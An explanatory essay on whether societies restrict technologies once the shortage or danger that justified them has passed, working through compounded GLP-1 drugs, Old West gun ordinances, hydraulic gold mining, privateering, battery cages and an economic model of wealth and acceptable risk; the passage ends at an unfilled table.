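# Why societies restrict technologies once the need that justified them has passed

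## What does it mean to allow a technology out of necessity?

Governments sometimes allow a technology they would otherwise forbid because people are short of something or in danger. For example, they may let pharmacists copy a medicine that has run out, or let factories run in wartime in ways that peacetime rules prohibit. When the shortage or war ends, someone has to decide whether to withdraw the permission. One possible generalisation is that societies usually do withdraw it, tolerating a risky technology while they need it and restricting it once they don't. If that is right, permission to use AI in a hospital short of nurses might last about as long as the shortage. Checking the generalisation against the historical record requires some care with terms.

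A *necessity-based permission* allows the use of a technology because of a shortage or a danger, not because the technology is generally acceptable. Regulators allow most technologies simply because they are useful, for example by being cheaper or faster than what came before. That justification fails if the technology stops being useful or turns out to do too much harm, whereas a justification based on necessity fails once the shortage or danger ends, even if the technology works as well as before. For example, a permission justified by an empty pharmacy shelf loses its justification when the shelf is restocked.

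It can be hard to tell whether a permission is based on necessity. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft policy on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take as medicines. Lupkin (2026), in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*, reported that small pharmacies may now prepare six peptides that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves American medicines, has not approved. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) cited "significant interest" in the peptides and a lack of approved products. This lack was not a shortage, because there was no approved drug to run out. In any market for new things, people normally want products that regulators have not yet approved, and if that counted as necessity, almost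 every permission would be necessity-based.

### Forms of permission

The legal form of a permission matters because it determines what happens if nobody acts. The loosest form is the absence of any rule. People use the technology because they need it, and they can go on using it until a legislature writes a rule. An *exemption* keeps a use lawful after a general ban on the technology, and it also lasts until somebody repeals it, unless it has an expiry date. A waiver releases a particular person or firm from a requirement, usually on conditions. A *derogation* is a temporary legal exception to a rule that otherwise stays in force, so the rule applies again automatically when the derogation expires.

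Under *enforcement discretion*, the rule stays in force, but the regulator announces that it will not act against a breach for a time. The peptide policy works this way and, by its own terms, gives nobody any rights and does not bind the department. Regulators can also allow a time-limited trial, for instance in a *regulatory sandbox*, where firms test a product under relaxed rules.

Lawmakers can attach a *sunset clause* to most of these, a provision that ends a law or permission on a set date unless they renew it. Supporters must then win a vote to keep the permission, whereas without the clause opponents would have to win a vote to end it. This difference matters to a firm that has built a factory relying on the permission. Many permissions are also *sector-specific*, which means they cover only one industry or activity. A *restriction* is any later rule that bans a use, narrows who may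 do it or where, or makes it conditional.

### How a need fades, and what follows

People say "the need faded" about at least four different developments. The emergency may end because the fighting stops or supply catches up. A *substitute* may arrive that meets the same need without too much expense or harm, so people still have the need but no longer depend on this technology to meet it. The society may grow richer, so that people who once accepted a danger in order to earn a living or eat can afford to refuse it. Or people may learn that the technology does more harm than they thought, even though they need it as much as before.

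A society may restrict a technology it once needed because the emergency ended, a substitute appeared, the society grew richer, or people learned more about the harm. Treating these as one explanation hides the cause, because they predict different timing. If the end of the emergency is the cause, restriction would come soon afterwards and be reversed if the emergency returned. If the substitute is the cause, restriction would wait for it, however long that takes. Regulators who apply an *essential-use* test make this a formal condition by keeping a use lawful where health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no acceptable alternative exists. Growing wealth would lead to restriction slowly and affect many technologies at once. New knowledge of harm would lead to restriction even during a shortage. Two or three of these changes can easily happen within a few years of each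 other, so it is important to check the order of dates in each case.

The permission then has four possible outcomes. It may lapse, which puts the old prohibition back in force. It may lapse but return with the next shortage. Regulators may narrow it to certain users, places or quantities. Or it may become permanent, either because a legislature writes it into ordinary law or because nobody ends it. When only part of the permission persists, this is called the *ratchet effect*, the tendency of powers or permissions gained in a crisis to shrink afterwards by less than they grew.

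### The copying of semaglutide and tirzepatide

A recent American case illustrates most of this, and its dates are unusually well documented. It involves semaglutide and tirzepatide, two injected drugs that treat diabetes and obesity. Semaglutide is the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, made by the Danish company Novo Nordisk, and tirzepatide is the active ingredient in Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both are called GLP-1 drugs, after the hormone they imitate.

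Compounding is the practice of mixing or altering ingredients to make a medicine, traditionally for one patient with an unusual need. State-licensed pharmacies compound under section 503A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and need a prescription for each patient. Outsourcing facilities compound under section 503B and can produce on a large scale without individual prescriptions. The FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before they reach patients, so Congress restricted the copying of commercially available drugs. Pharmacies may not make what is essentially a copy "regularly or in inordinate amounts", and outsourcing facilities may not make one at all.

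The Fifth Circuit's *Outsourcing Facilities Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) explains that this prohibition is "temporarily suspended" while the drug is on the FDA's official shortage list. Congress defined a shortage as a period when demand or projected demand for the drug in the United States exceeds supply, regardless of price.

Demand for semaglutide exceeded supply from 2022. Tenille Davis of the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, a trade group, told Chemistry World that the active ingredient never ran short, but Novo could not make enough of the injector pens. Compounders avoided the need for pens by putting the ingredient in vials for use with a syringe, which are much easier to make. At their peak in 2024, compounded versions made up an estimated 30% of the market for GLP-1 drugs, according to BioPharma Dive's *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market*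 (2026).

Meanwhile, the manufacturers expanded their production capacity. Lilly spent about $23 billion on this while its drugs were on the shortage list, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Outsourcing Facilities Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a companion ruling of the same name on tirzepatide. On 2 October 2024 the FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over. Compounders sued, and the agency took the decision back to re-examine it, then reached the same conclusion on 19 December. It declared the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. To avoid disrupting patients' treatment, the FDA (2026) announced wind-down periods of 60 days for pharmacies and 90 days for outsourcing facilities, during which it would not act against copying.

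| | Tirzepatide | Semaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| On the shortage list from | December 2022 (Mounjaro), April 2024 (Zepbound) | March 2022 (Wegovy), August 2022 (Ozempic) |
| FDA's finding that the shortage was over | 19 December 2024 | 21 February 2025 |
| End of 60 days, for pharmacies | 18 February 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| End of 90 days, for outsourcing facilities | 19 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |

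The pharmacies got slightly longer, until 5 March and 24 April, because the FDA waited for a judge to rule on the compounders' requests to block its decisions. Legally, then, the permission was an exemption that the FDA turned on and off by making a finding of fact, followed by a few months of enforcement discretion.

The plaintiffs were the Outsourcing Facilities Association, which represents the larger compounders, and a compounding pharmacy. They argued that the FDA should have given formal notice and taken public comment, and that it had got the facts wrong. District judge Mark Pittman refused to block either decision. He then upheld the FDA on tirzepatide in May 2025 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Federal judge upholds FDA removal of Zepbound, Mounjaro from shortage list*) and on semaglutide in June (Bloomberg Law, *Novo Nordisk, FDA Score Win in Weight Loss Drug Shortage Fight*, 2025).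 On 27 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, affirmed both judgments.

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the FDA had skipped a required procedure. It held that any such mistake was harmless because the compounders knew what the agency was considering and had sent it at least 34 submissions about semaglutide. The compounders also disputed the FDA's evidence on demand, part of which was Novo's sales and the number of filled prescriptions. Patients who could not get the drug appear in neither figure, so the compounders objected that using sales "assumes away the possibility of a shortage". The objection is fair, but the FDA had other evidence too. Novo reported at least 30 days of finished stock for every strength in January 2025, and it attributed wholesalers' unfilled orders from the previous autumn largely to hoarding and duplicate orders. The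 court found the agency's reasoning reasonable, which is a lower standard than finding it correct.

Fierce Healthcare's *FDA declares semaglutide shortage over, spelling end to compounded GLP-1 market* quotes Scott Brunner, head of the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, asking whether the FDA had counted the people, "likely hundreds of thousands", who would have to move to the branded drug once the compounded copies disappeared. Nobody seems to have had a firm number. The Outsourcing Facilities Association estimated 80 million compounded semaglutide prescriptions in a year, which at one a month would mean more than six million patients. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* gives Novo's own estimate for 2025 as one million people on any compounded GLP-1 drug. In April 2026 neither ingredient was back on the shortage list. That counts somewhat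 against the compounders' prediction of a renewed shortage, but it is a weak test because many patients never moved to the branded drugs.

They never moved, because the sellers found another legal basis. Section 503A lets a pharmacist alter a drug for a patient who needs a different version, such as someone allergic to an ingredient, even when there is no shortage. Telehealth companies, which prescribe online, switched to "personalized" versions. One was Hims & Hers, whose shares fell 25% on the day of the semaglutide finding. Novo sued it for patent infringement, then dropped the suit when the company agreed to stop advertising compounded alternatives and to offer Wegovy.

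More than a year after the wind-down, Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) reported that compounded versions still made up 18% of current use for weight loss, compared with 66% for brands. About 36% of people on compounded versions had switched from a brand, and about half of those gave cost or insurance as the main reason. The survey covered 5,065 adults, of whom 11% were current users, so the compounded group was probably about 100 people. That is enough to make the 18% informative, but probably only a few dozen people had switched, so the figures about them are rough.

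Cost explains much of this. Congress had defined the need by the quantity of medicine available, but many patients needed medicine they could afford. In February 2025, a month of Wegovy or Ozempic typically cost more than $1,000, while a compounded version cost under $200. The FDA could truthfully find that the shortage was over even though those patients were no better off. The price gap has since narrowed. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes a woman paying $250 a month for compounded tirzepatide when Lilly's site would have charged her $399.

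The FDA has spent 2026 enforcing the distinction between tailoring a drug and copying it. In February it said it would restrict the ingredients used in mass-marketed compounded GLP-1 drugs. AJMC's *FDA to Restrict Ingredients Used in Mass-Marketed Compounded GLP-1s* (2026) attributes the decision to misleading advertising and to drugs whose quality and safety the agency could not verify. In April the FDA warned that semaglutide mixed with vitamin B12 may still count as a copy, but said it would not pursue a pharmacy that filled four or fewer prescriptions for a copy in a month. On 1 May the FDA (2026) proposed to keep semaglutide and tirzepatide off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use without a shortage, because it saw no clinical need to include them. The comment period closed at the end of June, and the agency has been reviewing the comments since.

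In September the FDA sent a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy of Houston. According to a Chinese-language news report, *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), large numbers of prescriptions repeated the same claim of a "significant difference" for the individual patient, and the FDA, pointing to the volumes shipped, suggested that the claim was a pretext. The trade continues. In November, *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported experts' worries about the lucrative businesses that telehealth companies have built on compounded versions.

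The permission based on necessity lapsed within months of the finding. The practice that had grown up under it continued under a different permission, so anyone who codes the case should record the rule and the practice separately. The order of events also separates two causes. Supply caught up first, which ended the right to copy. Arguments about safety and advertising became prominent later, in efforts against the copying that remained.

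### Counting the permissions that survived

The weight-loss drugs are a clear example partly because Congress had decided in advance what would end the permission, and because two rich manufacturers had the data to show that the shortage was over and a strong incentive to submit it. Many permissions lack both features. The case therefore shows that a permission based on necessity can end when the need does, but it provides very little evidence of how often that happens.

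Adding more cases like it would not help if researchers find them by looking for technologies that governments have restricted, because that selects on the outcome. Suppose that governments grant 100 necessity-based permissions, later withdraw 20 and leave 80 standing. A researcher who starts from a list of restricted technologies will find the 20, all of which fit the pattern, and miss the other 80. Those are hard to find anyway, because once a permission has been permanent for a generation, people think of the technology as simply legal and forget that there was ever a shortage.

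Even a complete count would not show whether the end of the need caused the restrictions, since regulators restrict technologies for many reasons. As a hypothetical example, if they restricted 40 out of 100 permissions within twenty years of the need ending, and 35 out of 100 over a similar period where the need continued, the end of the need would account for at most five percentage points of the 40 percent.

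Without a register of such permissions to sample from, the practical remedy is to search deliberately for ones that were never withdrawn and to ask the same four questions of every case. The first is what the need was. The answer should come from what officials said when they gave the permission, because their account when they withdraw it may be tidier. The second is whether the need ended, and by whose measure. In 2025 the FDA would have answered that differently from a patient facing a bill of $1,000 a month. The third is what else changed in the same years, such as whether a substitute appeared, incomes rose or evidence of harm came in. The fourth is who decided. An agency that can end a permission by making a finding, using figures from the company that gains when it ends, is likely to act sooner than a legislature that needs a majority vote.

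## Which historical cases fit the pattern?

Frontier towns in the American West banned the carrying of guns, a federal court stopped hydraulic gold mining in California, the European powers abolished privateering, and the European Union (EU) banned the battery cage for hens. In all four cases, people had used the technology while in danger or short of something, and a restriction came later, but what happened in between differed a good deal. Privateering comes closest to the pattern, but only for some of the countries involved.

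### Guns in frontier towns

Settlers in the Old West carried guns because no rule stopped them and there were few police to rely on. In Smithsonian magazine's *Gun Control Is as Old as the Old West*, the legal scholar Adam Winkler describes a gun as a sensible precaution in open country, where a traveller might meet wild animals, outlaws or hostile tribes. But in towns, people expected visitors to hand in their guns and residents to leave theirs at home.

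In July 1867 the railway engineer Grenville Dodge chose the site of Cheyenne, in what is now Wyoming. Only 88 days later, on 30 September, the new city council made it unlawful for anyone but the police to carry a firearm, bowie knife or other dangerous weapon, openly or concealed. Offenders faced a fine of $5 to $100, up to 30 days in jail, or both. The police had to tell strangers about the rule and give them thirty minutes to comply. Roberts (2013) prints the full ordinance in *History of Gun Control Ordinances in Early-Day Wyoming Towns*.

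Other towns did much the same. In May 1870 The Abilene Chronicle printed an ordinance requiring anyone who brought a gun into that Kansas cattle town to deposit it "forthwith" at a house or store room. In Tombstone, an Arizona mining town, Ordinance No. 9 took effect on 19 April 1881. It banned carrying any deadly weapon in the city without a written permit, except on the way to deposit it or after collecting it (Famous Trials, *Ordinances Relevant in the Preliminary Hearing in the Earp-Holliday Case*). Six months later the police chief, Virgil Earp, tried to disarm a group of cowboys near the O.K. Corral, and three of them died in the gunfight.

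Writers often date Dodge City's ban to 1878, the year Smithsonian magazine says the town formed a government. Local history points to an earlier date. The Ford County Historical Society's *Dodge City Courts, 1876-1886* dates the town's municipal status to autumn 1875, and HistoryNet, a history magazine site, says the town elected its first mayor, council and marshal in April 1876. The wording of the ban comes from *Ordinance no. 66, §§ 1-3*, printed in the Dodge City Times in August 1882, but the archive that holds it gives the date as 1876.

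The historian Stephen Aron gives the usual explanation in the Smithsonian article, which is that civic leaders and influential merchants probably wanted people to move to the town, bring their families and invest, and a reputation for shootings would have kept them away. This is an inference about motive, but some evidence supports it. The Ford County Historical Society describes a later Dodge City council, full of merchants and storekeepers, that readily passed reforms of the saloon trade because the town wanted settlers and new business. Those reforms concerned vice, not guns, though the same sort of people passed them.

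Merchants also had a reason to be lenient with the cowboys. According to HistoryNet, Wichita collected fees from gamblers, prostitutes and saloonkeepers, which spared other businesses from licence taxes. By 1874 the town was enforcing its no-gun rule laxly, and a cowboy killed a black labourer on Main Street in front of hundreds of people while the marshal stood by.

Cheyenne banned guns before it had existed long enough to have any quiet years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that towns banned guns because the danger had passed. Three days after the council acted, the *Cheyenne Leader* complained of growing lawlessness across the country and guessed that at least two thirds of citizens went about armed. "They rely upon themselves for protection," the editor wrote disapprovingly. A wish to attract families fits this timing much better than a fading need does, since a town that wants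 settlers would want them from the start.

Dodge City seems to fit the pattern better. According to HistoryNet, the historian Robert Dykstra estimated that nine men, and possibly twelve, died violently in the town's first year, which began in 1872. He documented only 15 homicides from 1876 to 1885. The worst violence was therefore over by the time the town had a council that could pass a ban. In Tombstone, by contrast, the worst year was 1881 itself, when five people died, including the three near the O.K. Corral.

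The danger had fallen in Dodge City, was at its height in Tombstone and had barely had time to develop in Cheyenne, but all three towns had new local governments. Most of Roberts's other examples fit this pattern. Lusk incorporated about ten years after it was settled, then passed a ban as its sixth ordinance in 1898. Worland passed one as its ninth in 1906, the town's first year. Two towns are exceptions. Laramie dates from 1868, but the ordinance that Roberts found there dates from 1887, and Thermopolis had no rule against carrying. Still, bans tended to appear once a local government could make a rule and employ an officer to enforce it.

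Legislators considered necessity person by person. Arizona's 1889 law against carrying weapons exempted people who reasonably feared an attack so imminent that there was no time to have the attacker arrested (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *1889 Ariz. Sess. Laws no. 13*, 2020). Holton, a small Kansas town, let its mayor make an exception for someone in a legitimate business whose safety required it (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Holton, Kan. Rev. Ordinances No. 169, §§ 18-21*, 1905). Under these bans, people had to show that they were in danger to carry a weapon, which they had not had to do before.

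Some people at the time doubted that guns had ever met the need for protection. A. T. Packard, who edited a newspaper in the cattle town of Medora in Dakota Territory, wrote in 1885 that carrying one was "terribly useless" as protection. Collins (1999) quotes him and several other editors in *Gun Control and the Old West*, and adds that by 1882 a Texas cattle-raising association had banned cowboys from wearing six-shooters. These views come from employers and newspapermen, and cowboys left fewer records of their own.

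Gun-rights writers object that the ordinances are poor evidence of what towns wanted, because officers enforced them selectively. Gifford (2018), in *Did the Wild West Really Have More Gun Control than We Do?*, argues that the men who ran Dodge City and Tombstone used the bans to disarm their rivals in politics, business and crime. The Earps' friends carried guns in Tombstone without trouble. In Dodge City the ban applied only north of the railway tracks, known as the Dead Line, and south of them almost anything was allowed. Even north of the tracks, nobody charged a gambler with carrying a gun after he shot another gambler dead in the Long Branch Saloon in 1879.

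Part of this account rests on what Gifford's grandfather remembered of Tombstone. The police clearly did enforce the rule against some people. Gardner, in *What Set Off the Showdown at the O.K. Corral?*, cites a Dodge City court docket for the second half of 1878 that lists 18 arrests for carrying a concealed weapon or firing a gun in town, and 46 for disturbing the peace. The city marshal, Ed Masterson, had died that April while disarming a drunken cowboy. But a docket doesn't list the people whom the police left alone, so they could have made those 18 arrests and still shown a good deal of favouritism. Roberts too accepts that towns did not always enforce their bans. If Gifford is right about the motive, the case fits the pattern even less, because leaders who want to disarm their competitors don't have to wait until the streets are safe.

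The restriction did not last either. Winkler notes that a person can now carry a gun in Tombstone without a licence or permit, although Arizona is far richer and better policed than it was in 1881.

### Hydraulic gold mining

Hydraulic miners got gold out of hillsides by piping water down from several hundred feet above and firing it through a nozzle at a bank of gravel. The loosened gravel ran through long sluices, where pockets of mercury caught the gold, and everything else went into the nearest stream. In 1855 the nozzles were no more than an inch across. By 1884 they measured four to nine inches, and a single eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour. These figures come from *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.*, the judgment of the Circuit Court for the District of California that in effect ended the industry.

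After the miners asked for a study, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert spent years measuring how much earth hydraulic mining had moved, working for the US Geological Survey. Gilbert (1917), in *Hydraulic-Mining Debris in the Sierra Nevada*, estimated the total at 1,555 million cubic yards by 1909, nearly eight times as much as the digging of the Panama Canal. About 684 million of that came from the Yuba River basin. The judges in 1884 had used a figure of just over 100 million for the mines they were considering there.

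Much of the debris ended up on other people's land. In 1862 a great flood washed so much sand and gravel into the Sacramento Valley that landowners became alarmed. The deposits kept growing, and by 1884 they had buried more than 15,000 acres of farmland along the lower Yuba. Dr Teegarden, a former state senator for the county, lost 1,200 of his 1,275 acres under three to five feet of sand and received no compensation. Steamboats could no longer reach their old landing at Marysville, where the Yuba joins the Feather River.

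Marysville survived behind levees, with the riverbed higher than the land outside them. When a levee broke in 1875, the city flooded for the first time, although there was much less water than in 1862. Its citizens paid annual taxes of 2 to 7 per cent of the assessed value of their property, and much of the money went into raising the levees.

One of the property owners, Edwards Woodruff, sued the mining companies. The case took two years and produced 20,000 pages of testimony from more than 2,000 witnesses, according to Malakoff Diggins State Park's *Sawyer Decision*. The companies argued, among other things, that state and federal law had recognised hydraulic mining, that miners' customs allowed them to dump debris, and that they had done it long enough to acquire a right to continue. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer rejected these arguments on 7 January 1884. He held that only an express statute could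 make such a nuisance lawful, and that a California statute attempting to do so would be unconstitutional. He also held that once a plaintiff had clearly established his rights and their violation, the court could not consider the inconvenience to the defendants.

Because of that last point, the judgment did not address the question of need. Judge Matthew Deady, who agreed with Sawyer, wrote in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.* that he was "by no means unconcerned" about the large capital invested in the mines, but he still voted to stop them. An article from 1900 in the California Water Library mentions two million dollars spent on equipping a single mine.

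It is unclear whether the need for the mines had ended. About 700 million cubic yards of gold-bearing gravel still lay in the Yuba basin, and the owners wanted to wash it. The original need is also hard to identify, because no official ever stated a reason for allowing the dumping. The California Miners' Association offered one in 1904, when it told the president that the hydraulic miners' gold had helped maintain the government's credit during the Civil War and so save the Union. The gold may have done so, but the miners were making this argument forty years later, when they wanted their industry back. They had also been washing hillsides into rivers since well before the war, and they continued for almost twenty years after it.

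The damage from the mines got worse every year, and the people it hurt grew in number and became better able to fight it. By the 1880s, California's wheat crop was worth more than its gold. Farmers and townspeople also needed only to persuade a court that the mines were injuring them, rather than win a vote in a legislature where mining had supporters.

The mines might have survived if their debris could have been kept out of the rivers. In 1880 the state tried to hold it back with brush dams across the Yuba and the Bear, which cost more than $500,000 with their levees. The first ordinary flood of the next rainy season broke the Yuba dam in three places, and what remained later caught fire.

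In 1893 Congress let hydraulic mining resume under licence. *An act to create the California Debris Commission* set up a board of three army engineers. It banned hydraulic mining in the Sacramento and San Joaquin basins if the mining harmed navigation and the board had not approved it. To get approval, a mine owner had to give the government the right to regulate the mine's debris, build and pay for whatever dams the engineers ordered, and wait until they had inspected the work before starting to mine. The owner could then wash away only as much as the dams could hold. The board could later reduce that amount or revoke the permission.

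Few mine owners found it worthwhile to build debris dams. Good sites were scarce, and the gravel held so little gold per yard that the first ten years seemed to Gilbert to show that nobody could work the large deposits at a profit on those terms. In some places people were so secretive about mining that he suspected they were doing it illegally. The government finished two larger debris dams in about 1940, but low returns and a shortage of water kept most miners away.

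Gilbert's conclusion also reverses the pattern, because the restriction outlived its original justification and acquired a new one. By 1917, he wrote, the stress that had caused the restriction "no longer exists", because new flood works would let the valley's rivers carry more debris. He still wanted the debris controlled, for a reason that the farmers of 1884 had not raised. Sediment was filling San Francisco Bay, which weakened the tides that kept the harbour entrance deep.

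### Privateering

A privateer was a privately owned warship. In wartime a government could give its owner a letter of marque, a licence to capture enemy merchant ships. If a prize court approved the capture, the owner and crew could sell the ship and cargo and keep most of the money. So a country with a small navy could get a large one at almost no public expense. When the United States went to war with Britain in 1812, it had fewer than twenty warships, but it licensed about 500 privateers, which took more than a thousand British merchant ships.

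Permission for privateering depended more strictly on necessity than permission to carry a gun or use hydraulic mining. Governments granted it because of a war, and it lapsed when the war ended. For centuries it returned with the next war, so the European powers' agreement in 1856 never to bring it back needs explaining.

Britain and France entered the Crimean War as allies against Russia in 1854, but they had different traditions about what a navy could seize at sea. According to lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, they agreed on a compromise for that war only. Neither would take enemy goods from neutral ships or neutral goods from enemy ships, and both announced that they would not issue letters of marque. The encyclopedia entry *Paris, Declaration of* reports that the compromise worked well enough to suggest that the great powers would accept common principles.

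On 16 April 1856, two weeks after the peace treaty, seven powers signed a declaration that made the compromise permanent. Its first rule, in the text kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross, is that "Privateering is, and remains, abolished". Many wartime measures outlast their wars, but this one was a restriction.

Britain had by far the largest navy in the world and no longer needed privateers of its own, so it lost little by abolishing privateering. But that doesn't explain why it made a concession to secure abolition. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, a study of the declaration's origins, describes how Britain accepted wider rights for neutral trade, against its own long tradition, in exchange for an end to privateering. The main threat came from the United States. Privateering was "the linchpin of US strategy in case of a conflict with Britain",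 and Britain's huge merchant fleet gave American raiders plenty to capture.

The other powers invited the United States to join, and it declined. In July 1856 the secretary of state, William Marcy, explained that the United States chose not to keep a large navy or army, and that in a war it would rely on volunteers at sea as it relied on militia on land. The declaration would take those volunteers away while leaving the great navies free to capture American merchant ships. Marcy offered to sign if the powers would also protect all private property at sea from capture, apart from contraband. Britain, whose navy would have lost one of its main weapons, would not agree.

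Marcy made a good argument that Britain and France no longer needed privateers but the United States still did, and that the countries without the need were writing the rule for everyone. France had the second-largest navy in the world, so it too gave up little.

American policy on privateering changed as American needs did. When the southern states seceded in 1861, the Confederacy had almost no navy and invited privateers to attack northern shipping. The northern government, which now had the stronger fleet and the more exposed merchants, offered to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering, after all. Britain and France would accept only if its signature did not affect the war already under way, and the talks failed. In 1898, when it had a modern navy and was at war with Spain, the United States announced that it would not use privateers, though it has never signed the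 declaration.

For the naval powers, the order of events roughly fits the pattern. They built state navies, stopped depending on private ships, and then gave up the right to license them. Each also expected to lose more to other countries' privateers than it would gain from its own, which made that right easier to give up. In later wars, governments still armed merchant ships, but they commissioned the ships into their navies first.

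### Battery cages

A battery cage is a small wire cage that holds several laying hens. The cages are stacked in rows, and their floors slope so that the eggs roll out to where a worker or a belt can collect them. One person can look after thousands of birds this way, on very little land.

Eggs were scarce in Britain during the Second World War. The government rationed them, usually to about one per person a week, and supplied dried egg to make up the shortfall. After the war it wanted much more food from British farms, and the Agriculture Act of 1947 rewarded farmers for producing more by guaranteeing prices for several products, including eggs. The Act did not mention cages, and farmers could keep hens however they liked, subject to the ordinary law against cruelty.

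Battery cages are a difficult case for the pattern because they spread mostly after the shortage had ended. Eggs came off the ration in March 1953, and cages, which already existed, became the normal way of keeping hens in Britain over the next two decades. Farmers adopted them because they saved labour and made eggs cheap. The post-war drive for food gave intensive farming its start and its subsidies, but the technology stayed because it was profitable.

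In 1964 Ruth Harrison publicly criticised conditions on intensive farms in her book *Animal Machines*. The government responded by appointing a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell, which reported in December 1965. The committee said a farm animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, which a hen in a crowded cage could not do. It proposed limits on crowding but did not call for an end to cages. In 1968 Parliament passed a law against causing farm animals unnecessary pain or distress, and the ministry issued welfare codes that farmers could ignore without committing an offence.

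For the next thirty years the restrictions were slight. In the late 1980s the European Community set a minimum of 450 square centimetres for each caged hen, about three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. In 1996 the European Commission's scientific advisers concluded that the cages had severe inherent disadvantages for hens because they were small and bare. Three years later the EU adopted Directive 1999/74/EC, which raised the minimum to 550 square centimetres, banned the installation of new barren cages from 2003, and banned all use of barren cages from 1 January 2012.

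The directive still allowed farmers to keep hens in "enriched" cages, which give each bird 750 square centimetres along with a nest, a perch and some litter. Farmers could also switch to barns or free-range systems. The long delay gave them time to recover the cost of their existing cages, but many still missed the deadline. In January 2012 the Commission opened proceedings against 13 member states whose farmers had not all complied.

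Egg rationing in Britain ended 46 years before the directive and almost 59 years before the ban itself. If the end of the shortage caused the ban, it did so very slowly. The delay was shorter for arguments about harm, but the Brambell report still appeared 34 years before the directive. During those years, Europeans became much richer and could more easily afford more expensive eggs, and researchers developed the enriched cage. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most. But it's unlikely that legislators in 1999 were reacting to Europe having enough eggs, since it had had enough for decades.

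### The four cases compared

| | Need ended? | Substitute arrived? | Wealth rose? | Harm became clearer? | Power shifted? | Fits the simple pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier guns | In Dodge City, partly; in Cheyenne and Tombstone, no | Town police, at about the same time as the bans | Merchants hoped it would | Not much; the danger was obvious from the start | Yes, to new town councils | Only resembles it |
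| Hydraulic mining | No | No; the state's dams failed | Yes, especially in farming | Yes, with every flood | Yes, towards farmers and valley towns | Only resembles it |
| Privateering | For Britain and France, yes; for the United States, no | Yes, state navies | Yes, so there was more shipping to lose | Not much | Yes, towards the largest navies | Yes, for the naval powers |
| Battery cages | Yes, by 1953 | Yes, enriched cages and barns | Yes | Yes, from 1964 | Partly, towards campaigners and the EU | Only resembles it |

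Power shifted to some degree in every case, but that alone is weak evidence that the shift caused the restriction, because any restriction requires someone with the power to impose it. A shift is informative only if it is visible before the restriction and independently of it. California's farming boom and Britain's naval supremacy clearly meet this test. The frontier councils meet it less well, because the same event created each council and made its ban possible.

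The need is difficult to date in most of these cases because nobody recorded it when the use began. Privateering is the exception, since each letter of marque was tied to a particular war. It is also the only one of the four cases that fits the pattern. British unions left a similar record when they gave up workshop rules for the duration of the First World War. DDT provides a contrast, because governments restricted the insecticide while malaria was still killing people.

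## Do richer societies accept less risk from technology?

Rising wealth may have contributed to the EU's ban on battery cages, and economists have a general argument that it should also turn societies against technologies that endanger people. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of spending adds less to their lives, but staying alive to enjoy what they already have becomes worth more. A rich society may therefore refuse a risk that a poor one would take with the same technology.

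### The Russian roulette model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, developed this argument in *Life and Growth* (2016). A 2013 draft begins with a simple model that he calls Russian roulette. Each generation lives for one period, starts with consumption c (everything people buy and use), and decides whether to do research. Research usually produces an idea that raises consumption by a percentage g, but with a small probability p it causes a disaster that kills the whole generation. Without research, consumption stays at c and there is no risk of disaster.

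Economists write u(c) for utility, a measure of how good a period of life is for someone who consumes c. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so u(c) is also what a person loses by dying. Research is worth the risk if

(1 − p) × u(c(1 + g)) > u(c)

The left side is the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of being richer, and the right side is the utility of staying put.

Jones then converts utility into consumption, which makes it easier to see what decides the matter. If u′(c) is the utility that one extra unit of consumption adds, then u(c)/u′(c) is the value of a period of life in units of consumption. When g is small, the condition above is roughly the same as

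g > p/(1 − p) × u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

The last term is the value of life as a multiple of consumption. If that multiple rises as people get richer, the same percentage gain justifies a smaller risk.

Jones (2023) estimates in *The A.I. Dilemma* that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. He starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, which is typical for Americans. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000, while consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. A year of life can be worth more than a year's consumption because the first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, which people value at far more than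 they pay for them.

### A worked example

Suppose that a technology raises consumption by 10% and carries a one-off chance p of death, and that utility is u = 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption. A person with c = 1 has a utility of 4, which the extra consumption would raise to about 4.091. The highest acceptable p is therefore 1 − 4/4.091, or about 2.2%. Someone ten times richer has a utility of 4.9, which the same percentage gain would raise only to about 4.909, so the highest acceptable p is about 0.19%. The richer person has less to gain because utility under this formula always stays below 5, and theirs is already close to that limit.

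The result depends heavily on the formula for utility. If u = 4 + ln c, a 10% gain in consumption adds 0.095 to utility at every level. The richer person still has more to lose, 6.3 instead of 4, but the highest acceptable risk falls only from about 2.3% to 1.5%. If u = 2√c, the highest acceptable risk doesn't fall.

| Consumption | u = 5 − 1/c | u = 4 + ln c | u = 2√c |
|---|---|---|---|
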